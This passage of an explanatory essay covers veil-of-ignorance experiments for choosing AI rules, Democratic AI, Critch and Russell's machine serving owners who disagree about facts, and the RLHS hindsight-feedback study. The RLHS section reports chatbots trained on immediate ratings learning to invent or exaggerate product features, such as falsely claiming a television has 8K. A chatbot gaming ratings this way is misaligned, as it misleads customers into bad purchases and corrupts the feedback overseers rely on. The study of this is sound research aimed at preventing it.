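The fourth study makes caution a more plausible explanation. The researchers told participants that the other players were bots, which left nobody else to be fair to. Participants behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst-off than participants who were not behind it. But mentions of fairness predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did (30% to 9%), so some participants may have been fair out of habit from ordinary life.

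### After the veil lifts

After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a field for a hypothetical further round and asked which rule they would choose now. For some participants, the rule they first chose had helped them but would no longer do so. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen the worst-off rule behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. People who had chosen the maximising rule behind the veil were less likely to keep it. Only 29% did so after moving to a poor field, compared with 33% of those who had chosen it knowing their field.

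Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence for Rawls's claim that people keep endorsing what they chose behind the veil. But the people who choose the worst-off rule behind the veil are a different mix from those who choose it knowing their fields. Suppose 40% of people always choose that rule on principle, while the other 60% choose whatever benefits them and guess when they can't tell. If they know their fields, everyone in a poor field chooses the worst-off rule, and 40% of them keep it after moving to a rich one. Behind the veil, 70% choose it, the 40% with principles plus half of the rest. If they then learn they are in a rich field, 40 out of 70, or 57%, keep it. In this example, supporters who chose behind the veil are more likely to keep the rule, even though the veil changed nobody's views.

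The result is still useful to a developer, because a rule needs less frequent revision if most of its supporters still choose it when it no longer benefits them. But participants gave up no money by continuing to support the rule in a hypothetical round. The effect also disappeared in the fourth and fifth studies.

### Votes from people who have played

People can also choose a rule after living under it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to design a rule that people would vote for. In their game, four players each receive coins every round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

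Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers compared their system's rule with three familiar rules, which would divide the fund as follows.

| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 |
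| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing. Paying people according to how many coins they contributed preserves the original inequality. Under the last rule, the richer player gets back only half of what she put in, so she has little reason to contribute, which leaves less for everyone.

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. The resulting rule was close to the last one in the table, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins. New players tried it and one of the other rules for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again for money. In the main experiment, which by coincidence also had 2,508 participants,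 the system's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against payment by coins contributed and 54.5% against payment by fraction. When the starting coins were most unequal, it did no better than payment by fraction.

These voters weren't behind a veil, because each kept the same number of coins throughout and knew it when voting. In pilot tests, Koster and colleagues had found that the best predictor of a vote was how much the voter had received relative to their starting coins, so they made their simulated voters vote on that basis. The system therefore learned what would satisfy people who knew their own positions and had seen the results.

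These voters learned from experience what someone choosing from a description could easily miss. The researchers also trained a rival rule on simulated players who maximised their own returns. When starting coins were unequal, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. Across all conditions, 57% of voters preferred the first system's rule. Rawls's parties know how people respond to incentives, so they could have foreseen that the richer player would stop contributing, but ordinary people behind an experimental veil may not foresee it.

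Voting on a rule protects minorities less well than choosing it behind the veil of ignorance. A rule that gives three players 1 coin each and takes 10 from the fourth would win by three votes to one. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would lose 1.75 coins on average, so she would reject it. Google DeepMind (2022) notes in its account of the experiment that the minority in this game were the players who started with more. If three players had started rich and one poor, the same method might have produced a much harsher rule.

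### The last ventilator

People who know who they are can also use the veil as an exercise. During the first wave of the pandemic, researchers asked Americans whether it is acceptable for a hospital to give its last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old. In the scenario, the 65-year-old arrives first, and staff are already preparing to use the ventilator when the 25-year-old arrives moments later. Whichever patient gets it will live to 80, and the other will die.

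One group answered the moral question straight away. The other first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient and said what they would want purely for themselves. Giving the ventilator to the older patient would mean an even chance of living 15 more years or dying at 25, while giving it to the younger would mean an even chance of living 55 more years or dying at 65. In a first study of 414 people, 73% of the group that did this exercise wanted the younger patient to have the ventilator. When the same group then answered the moral question, 66% called that choice acceptable, compared with 53% of those who had skipped the exercise. In a second study, which analysed 1,256 participants, the figures for the moral question were 61% and 53%.

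The exercise had its largest effect on older people. Among participants aged 60 or over, 33% of those who answered straight away accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 62% of those who did the exercise first. After the exercise, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between age groups. Only 110 participants were aged 60 or over, so the 62% comes from a small group.

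Utilitarianism and maximin both favour serving the younger patient in the ventilator case. The worst result of serving the older patient is a death at 25, while the worst result of serving the younger one is a death at 65. The researchers describe the veil as favouring the utilitarian answer here, whereas it favoured the worst-off in the harvesting game. But someone could agree with either Harsanyi or Rawls and make the popular choice in both cases.

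An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether the veil works merely by making people calculate. Participants considered a self-driving car that could kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians. One group imagined a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger, and another imagined a 9-in-10 chance. Both had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but only the first group imagined an equal chance of being each person. That group was more willing to approve of saving the nine.

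### Ignorant or merely early?

Choosing a rule early is different from choosing it without knowing one's own position. Both groups in the harvesting game chose the assistant's rule before the harvest, but one group already knew who had the poor fields. Conversely, if a hospital board reviews last year's decisions with the patients' names and ages removed, its members can't favour patients like themselves, even though the decisions have already been made.

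The odds also differ, because people's real chances before an event are often unequal. Car users and people who never ride, for example, face different risks from a car's crash program. Behind Harsanyi's veil, everyone imagines having the same chance of being either, so a program can seem good to them even if it worsens the actual prospects of people who never ride.

In Diamond's kidney example, a person who doesn't know whether she is Ann or Bob has a 50% chance of getting the kidney whether the hospital tosses a coin or simply gives it to Ann. If she cares only about her chances of getting the kidney, she has no reason to ask for the toss, because she already has an even chance behind the veil. But the real Bob has a chance only if the hospital tosses the coin.

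The veil doesn't settle the dispute about Ann and Bob's gamble either, because Harsanyi's chooser would accept it and a maximin chooser would refuse. People also may not treat the veil as a way of being impartial. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of experiments, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report that people's preferences behind a veil differ from their preferences as a social planner. A developer who asked people "what would you want if you could be anyone?" would therefore collect different preferences from one who asked "what is fair to these people?"

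### Hiding bias and hiding knowledge

The ventilator researchers interpret the change in older people's answers as the removal of a self-serving bias. That is probably part of it, but the exercise also told people how many years each patient stood to gain and asked them to choose in their own interest. The question gave no weight to the older patient having arrived first. It may have distracted people from that patient's claim even if they think arriving first creates a real one, as Machina's mother thought winning the toss did for the child who won.

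Critics of Rawls raise a broader version of this worry. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, reviews their argument that people's identities can reveal harms that an abstract chooser would miss. Someone asked to forget her race may also have to forget what racism has done to her. He adds that people can't fully forget who they are anyway, since a wealthy person behind the veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy.

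The harvesting game provides little evidence about whether a veil hides useful experience, because the researchers assigned the fields at random and nobody had spent years working a poor one. The veil removed self-interest, but the participants had little experience for it to hide. When people choose rules for a medical assistant, the patients who know most about the illness also have the most to gain, so a veil would hide their knowledge along with their stake in the outcome.

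*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer that let people gain some experience before a veiled choice. Students chose between principles for distributing income, and were then randomly assigned to income classes and paid accordingly. After four such rounds, they had to agree in groups of five on one principle for a final round with higher stakes, without knowing which class they would be in or what the incomes would be. Of 34 groups, 23 chose to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed minimum. Only one chose to maximise the lowest income, and only one chose to maximise the average with no conditions. Two wanted a limit on inequality, and seven failed to agree.

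Weidinger and colleagues offered only the two extremes, so participants who wanted a guaranteed minimum had to pick whichever rule seemed closer. They suggest testing mixed rules for AI assistants. In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel described their work as a proof of concept and said that setting such rules requires democratically legitimate procedures. They expect people's views about AI to change over time, so even a fair choice behind the veil might need to be repeated.

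### Language models behind the veil

Some later work puts AI models behind the veil instead of people. Neuman suggests that a language model might approach impartiality differently from a person, since it has learned from many people's points of view and has no social position of its own. He warns that it may merely repeat the views of those who write the most, or the cautious language that its developers rewarded. To test this, he proposes giving models different identities, then no identity, then an equal chance of being anyone. He would also replace familiar groups with invented ones, to see whether a model responds to which group is worse off or to the groups' names.

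Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. Of 33 groups, 29 chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups. The agents' choices varied with the model and the language. With models from Chinese developers, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 using American models. When the researchers described the agents in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the guaranteed minimum and 4 failed to agree. In Spanish, 17 chose it and 15 failed to agree.

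The agents had no real income to gain or lose, so self-interest can't explain these differences. A developer who asked models to choose an assistant's rule would influence the answer by picking the model and the language.

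## One machine, two owners who disagree about the facts

The owners of a shared machine, unlike people behind a veil of ignorance, know who they are and what they want, but they may disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell (2017) examine this case in *Servant of Many Masters*, with an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to one of them or half to each. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, half is worth 20, and getting none is worth 0. Neither of them cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither has changed their mind because of it.

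They have to choose the robot's policy before they see the cake. The robot could split the cake between them, or they could bet on the color, with Alice getting the whole cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from the bet, and Bob expects the same, so both prefer it to sharing.

| | Each expects beforehand | Total if red | Total if green |
|---|---|---|---|
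| Share | 20 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Bet | 27 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 0 + 30 = 30 |

Whatever the colour, the bet leaves the owners with 10 less in total than splitting the cake evenly would, because the second half is worth only 10 to someone who already has the first half, but 20 to someone who has none. Neither owner minds, because each expects the other to go without. Their expectations add up to 54, more than any division of the cake could provide.

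The cake bet looks bad afterwards even to a planner who only adds up utilities. The same is true of the two friends' bet on a match, but not of Ann and Bob's gamble for 10 or 1.

### How the weights move

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would give one owner a higher expected utility without giving the other a lower one. Each owner's expected utility depends on their own beliefs, and by this standard the bet is Pareto-optimal. If the owners had the same beliefs, then by Harsanyi's theorem they could build a robot that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell prove that no such robot can carry out the bet.

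Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing scores 20 whatever r is. The robot therefore always gives Alice the cake if r is above two-thirds, always gives it to Bob if r is below one-third, and always shares it in between. At exactly two-thirds, sharing ties with giving Alice everything, so the robot could let the colour break the tie. But Bob would then get at most half a cake, so he could expect at most 20.

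A Pareto-optimal policy does maximise a weighted sum, but the sum is of the expected utilities that the owners calculate beforehand, each from their own beliefs. With equal weights, the robot maximises

½ (0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Alice's utility if green) + ½ (0.1 × Bob's utility if red + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green)

The robot can choose separately for each colour, so we can collect the terms for a red cake, which are 0.45 × Alice's utility + 0.05 × Bob's. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed.

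Critch and Russell's theorem extends this to a machine that makes many decisions and observations for any number of *principals*, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts. At each step, a Pareto-optimal machine must judge how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and it must weight principal j in proportion to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations)

where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ(observations) is the probability that principal j gave to what the machine has since observed, given its own actions. So the weight shifts towards whoever predicted better. If the principals always assign the same probabilities, they all gain or lose by the same factor, the relative weights never change, and Harsanyi's formula returns.

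Small disagreements can add up. Suppose a new cake arrives every day, and Alice thinks each has a 60% chance of being red while Bob thinks 40%. After one red cake, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot still shares, because 0.6 × 30 is only 18. After a second red cake, they are about 0.69 and 0.31, and Alice gets the whole cake. Certainty is dangerous under this rule, because if Bob had been certain that the first cake would be green, a red one would have reduced his weight to zero, and no later correct prediction could restore it.

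Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. According to the conference's published reviews (NIPS, 2018), its two principals want it to reach different squares of a grid. One thinks the agent's moves always work as intended, and the other thinks they are partly random. The agent came to favour whichever principal's model better explained its observations.

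The formula is the same as Bayes's rule for a machine that is unsure which owner is right. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that the machine, oddly, behaves as if either Alice is right about the world and her utility is the correct one to maximise, or Bob is right about both. Critch accepts that many people think it is a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" this way. A red cake is a good reason to trust Alice's next forecast, but it is hard to see why the machine should also care more about what she wants. The only reason available is that both owners preferred such a machine beforehand.

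### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, that this preference should count for very little. *Spurious unanimity* is agreement about what to do between people whose reasons conflict. Alice and Bob disagree about who should have the cake and about its colour, but the two disagreements cancel out, so they agree on what to do.

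Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want their old way of life to end and think the bridge will end it. The others want to keep that way of life and think the bridge will leave it intact while adding a little convenience. Everyone therefore favours the bridge, and a donor has offered to pay for it. Mongin thinks the donor should not treat this unanimity as a case for building it.

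The argument is that a planner needs reasons for a decision, and that a preference is not in itself a reason. If the planner may use only the people's own reasons, and those reasons conflict, they don't justify a decision. The planner might still approve of the bridge, but only by deciding that one group is right. Someone who decides that Alice is right about the cake can't cite Bob's consent in favour of the bet, because by Alice's probabilities Bob can expect only 3.

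Mongin's argument holds even if everyone is rational. It also supports his earlier theorem about planners who use one set of probabilities and one utility function. If people differ in both beliefs and tastes, under some technical conditions such a planner can respect unanimous preferences only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities unchanged. Under a stronger form of the Pareto principle, even that is impossible.

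This result does not apply to Critch and Russell's robot because the robot's score for an outcome depends on the colour of the cake. It scores "Alice has the whole cake" at 27 when the cake is red and 3 when it is green, although neither owner cares about colour. Mongin's framework excludes utilities that change in this way.

The ex ante Pareto principle favours the bet, while statewise dominance, for a planner who adds up utilities, favours sharing. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, propose that each principle should bind a planner only where both rank the options the same way. This removes the contradiction but gives the planner no guidance about the cake.

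### Unanimity where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) offer a more definite rule in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths. Both are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight, although at least one must be badly wrong.

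Under their rule, the group has to follow a unanimous preference between options only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This covers a coin toss but not the duel or the cake bet. They prove that if a group follows this rule and maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted combination of theirs. If Alice and Bob count equally in both, the group thinks a red cake is 50% likely and values sharing at 40 and the bet at 30, so it shares.

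Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel on the grounds that both men want it. They don't claim that the duel shouldn't take place. They also had a political reason to look for a workable rule for combining everyone's preferences. If there were no such rule, a government might feel excused from trying to represent the people who voted against it.

However, people can agree about a probability and all be wrong, even when an outsider could detect the mistake. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn and see only their own. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, each person puts the ball back after drawing, and both happen to draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each is 90% sure that there was exactly one white draw. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that there were two. Averaging their beliefs would still assign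 a 90% probability to something that is certainly false.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to the 2004 rule partly because of cases like this. They also argue that one theorem shouldn't settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how much each person's welfare should count, which is a question of ethics. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from unanimity about events, such as the result of a roulette wheel, to which people with very different beliefs still assign nearly the same probabilities. The group can then form its beliefs in some other way. After a red cake, a robot designed this way could rely more on Alice's forecasts while still giving Bob half of every cake.

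The urn example also suggests that the owners should first share what they know. If the two people in the example tell each other their answers, both will realise that there were two white balls. Alice and Bob may also disagree because each has seen evidence that the other hasn't. Critch and Russell assume that the owners have already taken each other's views into account and still disagree. Critch lists the exchange of information as an open problem, and suggests that one owner might give up some weight in return for what the other knows.

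### A test for bets

A rule that uses only agreed probabilities misses many sensible deals between people who disagree. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) tries to exclude bets while still allowing those deals. It compares two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and they bet a dollar each. The mathematics is identical, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, whereas a taste for apples or bananas can't be mistaken.

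Under the *no-betting condition*, a deal counts as an improvement if everyone involved actually prefers it and there is a single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds those probabilities.

The cake bet fails because no single probability makes both Alice and Bob prefer it to sharing. If p is the probability that the cake is red, Alice prefers the bet when 30p > 20, so p must be above two-thirds. Bob prefers it when 30(1 − p) > 20, so p must be below one-third. This calculation doesn't add Alice's utility to Bob's, so it is more secure than comparing 30 with 40, which assumes that a unit of utility means the same for each of them.

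If the owners' tastes were different, they could share a belief and both choose the same instructions for the robot. Suppose Alice can't eat green cake and Bob can't eat red. If both believe red and green are equally likely, each expects 15 from the colour rule and only 10 from half of whatever cake arrives, so both would choose the colour rule.

A start-up can also pass the test. In the paper's example, a founder is 90% sure that her company will succeed but is unwilling to risk her own million dollars. An investor who puts the chance at 30% would supply the money in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if the investor also put the chance at 90%.

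Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second part of their condition is equivalent to a test on outcomes. A deal passes if, for every set of fixed weights on the people involved, it gives a higher weighted sum than the alternative in at least one possible outcome. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 15 and sharing scores 20 for either colour, so the bet fails this test too.

One practical advantage is that a machine could run this test knowing only its owners' utilities and the terms of the deal, not their beliefs. But the result depends on which possibilities the deal covers. Suppose the owners add a clause for a golden cake, which would be worth 100 to each under the bet and 20 to each under sharing. Both are certain there will be no golden cake, but the bet now passes the test because both would expect 32 from it if the golden cake had a 20% chance and red and green had 40% each.

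In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the deal no matter whose actual beliefs are used to judge it. This closes the loophole, since neither owner believes in the golden cake. But a machine can apply the test only if it knows what each person believes.

Real owners may not have exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original condition may then be too narrow. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when each person has a set of probabilities they consider possible, a modified Pareto principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes, even if everyone has the same set.

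One could also reject the whole approach and say that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs, just as they are entitled to their own tastes. This reply is strongest when two adults are betting their own cake, as Ann and Bob are. Gilboa and colleagues disagree with it, but they think the case for restricting bets is strongest when an institution manages other people's money. A pension fund can't excuse poor returns by saying that it had adopted optimistic beliefs on its members' behalf. Governments that share a machine would be in a similar position, because their citizens would bear the loss.

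### The alternative may be a race

Critch and Russell begin their defence of the bet with what happens if the owners don't reach an agreement. If a shared machine isn't attractive enough, each party will build its own. A family might end up with several domestic robots that have conflicting instructions, and two countries could end up in an arms race that leaves each less time to make its system safe.

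Suppose Alice and Bob are countries, and each is 90% sure of winning a race to build a machine alone. Because of the haste, winning is worth only 25, and losing is worth 0. Each expects 22.5 from the race, 20 from sharing and 27 from the bet, so both would refuse to share but would accept the bet. The race would produce 25 in total and the bet 30, so honouring the bet is better than refusing it on principle and letting them race.

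The no-betting condition supports this conclusion because it compares options in pairs. Racing is also a bet on conflicting beliefs, and it is more wasteful than the explicit bet. If both countries believed that each colour was equally likely and that each country was equally likely to win the race, both would expect 15 from the bet and 12.5 from the race. That shared belief would lead both to prefer the bet to the race, although no shared belief would lead both to prefer the bet to sharing.

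This doesn't justify the largest bet the owners would like to make. A machine could use a random draw to follow the bet 40% of the time and share the cake otherwise. Each country would expect 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 20 = 22.8, just enough to keep them from racing. This policy isn't Pareto-optimal by the owners' own beliefs, since both would rather bet every time, but the average total would be 36 instead of the 30 they would get by always betting.

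People may not insist on Pareto-optimality. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that human principals would agree to such a policy or feel good about it, because people often choose a fairer arrangement over a Pareto-optimal one. Pareto-optimality also barely constrains the starting weights. Critch notes that even a machine that serves only one player is Pareto-optimal.

A principal can sometimes gain by misreporting her beliefs, although another reviewer thought the benefit of supplying an accurate model of the world would remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose Alice thinks a red cake is 60% likely, while Bob still thinks it is 10% likely. If she reports this honestly, the robot gives her the cake if it is red and gives it to Bob if it is green, so she expects 18. If she reports 50% instead, Bob's weight after a green cake falls from 0.69 to 0.64, which is below two-thirds, so the robot shares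 the cake. She still gets the whole cake if it is red, so by her real beliefs she expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Critch lists incentives to misreport beliefs among the problems still to solve.

### When Bob sees the red cake

Critch and Russell's case for such contracts holds only if the principals remain "willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled". A principal who loses a bet over a single cake goes without cake once, but if the machine runs for years, the weight it gives the loser's preferences may never recover.

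Suppose the robot will divide ten cakes from a baker who makes only one colour. Alice is 90% sure the colour is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. The first cake is red, so both now know the rest will be red too. They agree about all the facts, but the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 because neither owner can predict better than the other from then on. Alice gets all ten cakes, worth 300, and Bob gets nothing. Sharing would have given them 200 each.

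Alice can tell Bob that he has had his chance, as the mother in Machina's example tells Benjamin. Bob accepted the terms, and would have taken all ten cakes if they had been green. But Benjamin could really have won the toss, whereas the baker may have chosen red long before Alice and Bob made their bet. Bob's 90% chance was only his own estimate. That makes the result harder to defend as a fair draw, so the main reason to hold him to it is that he agreed to the bet.

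Whatever Bob owes Alice, he has little reason to keep the robot running, because any machine of his own would serve him better. If he can unplug the shared one, he can demand half of each remaining cake. Alice may foresee this before she signs. With a single cake, if she expects Bob to force an even split when he loses but would give him the whole cake when she loses, the bet is worth only 18 to her (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0), and she will prefer to share. The owners could make the robot impossible to unplug, but then neither could stop it if it malfunctioned. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals keep some control after building the system.

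Another option is to limit the bet to what the loser will still accept. Suppose that after the first cake, the loser could leave and get 12 a day from a separate robot, or 108 over the remaining nine days. The shared robot could give the winner the first four cakes and split the last six. The loser would then get 120 by staying, and the winner would get 240, so Bob would have a reason to leave the robot switched on even after seeing a red cake. Beforehand, each owner expects 0.9 × 240 + 0.1 × 120 = 228, which is less than the 270 they expect from betting on all ten cakes but more than the 200 from sharing them. The smaller bet still fails the no-betting condition when compared with sharing, and it wastes 40 of the 400 that sharing would produce.

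## Rating a chatbot's advice before and after living with it

Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice has usually rated the conversation before the set arrives and she can find out whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on ratings from before that point and others on ratings from after it, then compared the advice they gave.

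### A television of unknown resolution

In one test conversation, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the store's data, which the customer can't see.

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation told her that B was the cheapest set with 8K, so she bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

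Liang and colleagues score each purchase from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. C scores 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. B scores −1 if it turns out to lack 8K.

When the conversation ends, the customer who chose B thinks she has saved $428. Her rating depends on what she expects from the television, which she learned from the chatbot. A chatbot can raise that rating by finding her a better television or by making her think it has found one, and training on the rating rewards both. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. In their experiments, the chatbots began to invent or exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones.

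### Foresight value and hindsight value

The *foresight value* of a conversation is the utility the user expects afterwards, according to her own prediction of what will happen. The *hindsight value* is her expected utility according to a *world model*, a system that predicts what will follow from her decision. In simplified notation, both are

E[U(outcome; θ)]

where θ stands for her preferences. The foresight value weights the outcomes by her beliefs after the conversation, and the hindsight value weights them by the world model's predictions.

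In another test conversation, none of the televisions had 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Suppose it instead claims that one does, and the customer is 95% sure this is true. Ignoring differences in price, her foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. The hindsight value, estimated by a world model with access to the store's data, is −1. Training on foresight therefore rewards the false claim, while training on hindsight penalises it.

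The false claim still affects the hindsight value, because it leads her to buy the wrong television. But it no longer affects the forecast of how the purchase will turn out. The developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that keeping the forecast independent of the chatbot's claims matters more than the accuracy of the world model, since a chatbot gains nothing by distorting expectations that don't count towards its score. But errors in the world model can still do harm. If it underestimates how often cheap televisions break, the chatbot will learn to recommend them too often.

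### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real customers to live with bad purchases would be slow and would harm some of them, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. After each conversation, a simulated customer decided what to buy, and a world model supplied the result, such as whether the television had 8K. A simulated evaluator judged which of two shops had given better service only after the result was known. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, acted as both evaluator and world model, and two smaller Llama models served as the chatbots.

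The researchers built three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. For each setting, the researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons and kept 1,200 further examples for testing.

These are the marketplace results for one of the chatbots, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

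| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| End of conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, because every other result scores zero or more. The last row supports the argument about inaccurate world models, since the small model predicted outcomes less accurately but still raised utility above zero.

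In this experiment, the chatbot kept producing new replies during training and learned from their scores. When it learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, end-of-conversation feedback did less damage, with a utility of −0.51. One likely reason is that trying new replies gives a chatbot more chances to discover which false claims please people.

Restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern. Training on shopping also affected the other chatbot's truthfulness outside shopping. Its average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up facts was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on end-of-conversation feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

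### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a product to look for and a feature it must have. Half used a chatbot trained on end-of-conversation feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants chose questions from a menu, read replies that the chatbots had generated in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it had the required feature, rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return the product.

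| | Trained on end-of-conversation feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical. A developer who saw only those ratings would have slightly preferred the chatbot whose customers mostly returned their purchases. For that chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility, so even a very high rating was not evidence of good advice.

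However, participants spent none of their own money and received no television to live with. The "outcome" was a message about a feature that the researchers had told them to want. The study shows that ratings fall when people discover that a claim was false, but not whether people who ask for 8K are glad to have it a year later.

The simulated evaluator seems to have been a fair substitute for people in this narrow task. In a separate study of ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each, the majority preferred the same shop as the evaluator in every scenario.

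### Better beliefs, same tastes

The hindsight value is an average over simulated outcomes, so despite its name, it isn't what a particular customer prefers once she knows how things turned out. It uses the same θ as the foresight value and replaces her beliefs but not her tastes. It therefore resembles the ex ante preference she would have if she had the world model's information.

Simulating outcomes helps the traveller who pays £80 to insure against an expected loss of £20, because her only mistake is about the odds. The traveller who books a week of nightclubs in January but wants quiet by August benefits only if the simulation also predicts the change in θ. Liang and colleagues suggest tailoring the simulated outcomes to each user's preferences and risk tolerance, but that doesn't account for tastes that change.

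Averaging one person's ex post judgements gives the same answer as her ex ante preference if the odds are right, as in the original example of the traveller's insurance. But this works only if the judgements include how much better one result is than another, and a comparison shows only which is better.

Suppose an evaluator compares two assistants after a simulated trip, one that recommended insurance and one that advised against it. Nine times in ten the traveller stays well, and the evaluator prefers the advice against insurance because it saved her £80. When she falls ill, the evaluator prefers the advice to buy it, which saved her £920. A reward model trained on these comparisons, with access to the conversations but not the outcomes, will score the advice against insurance higher by about 2.2 points on the usual S-shaped curve, because it wins 90% of the time. Yet following that advice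 costs the traveller £20 on average.

The shopping experiments mostly avoid this problem because luck plays little part in whether a television has 8K. For insurance, medicine or investments, a developer could ask evaluators to rate the size of each gain or loss, or show them all the outcomes with their probabilities before they choose.

The developer must also decide how far ahead the evaluator should look. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation runs for N steps, the error in comparing two chatbots' expected utilities is at most

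γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 when N is 0, about 2.2 when N is 20 and 0.09 when N is 50. So the error shrinks quickly with the number of steps, but for a mortgage, one step might be a year.

A rating given in hindsight also depends on what the evaluator sees at the end. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended the $950 one as the only suitable option, and she bought it. It did have adjustable racks, so nothing in the outcome showed that she could have saved $180. Her utility was 770/950, or about 0.81.

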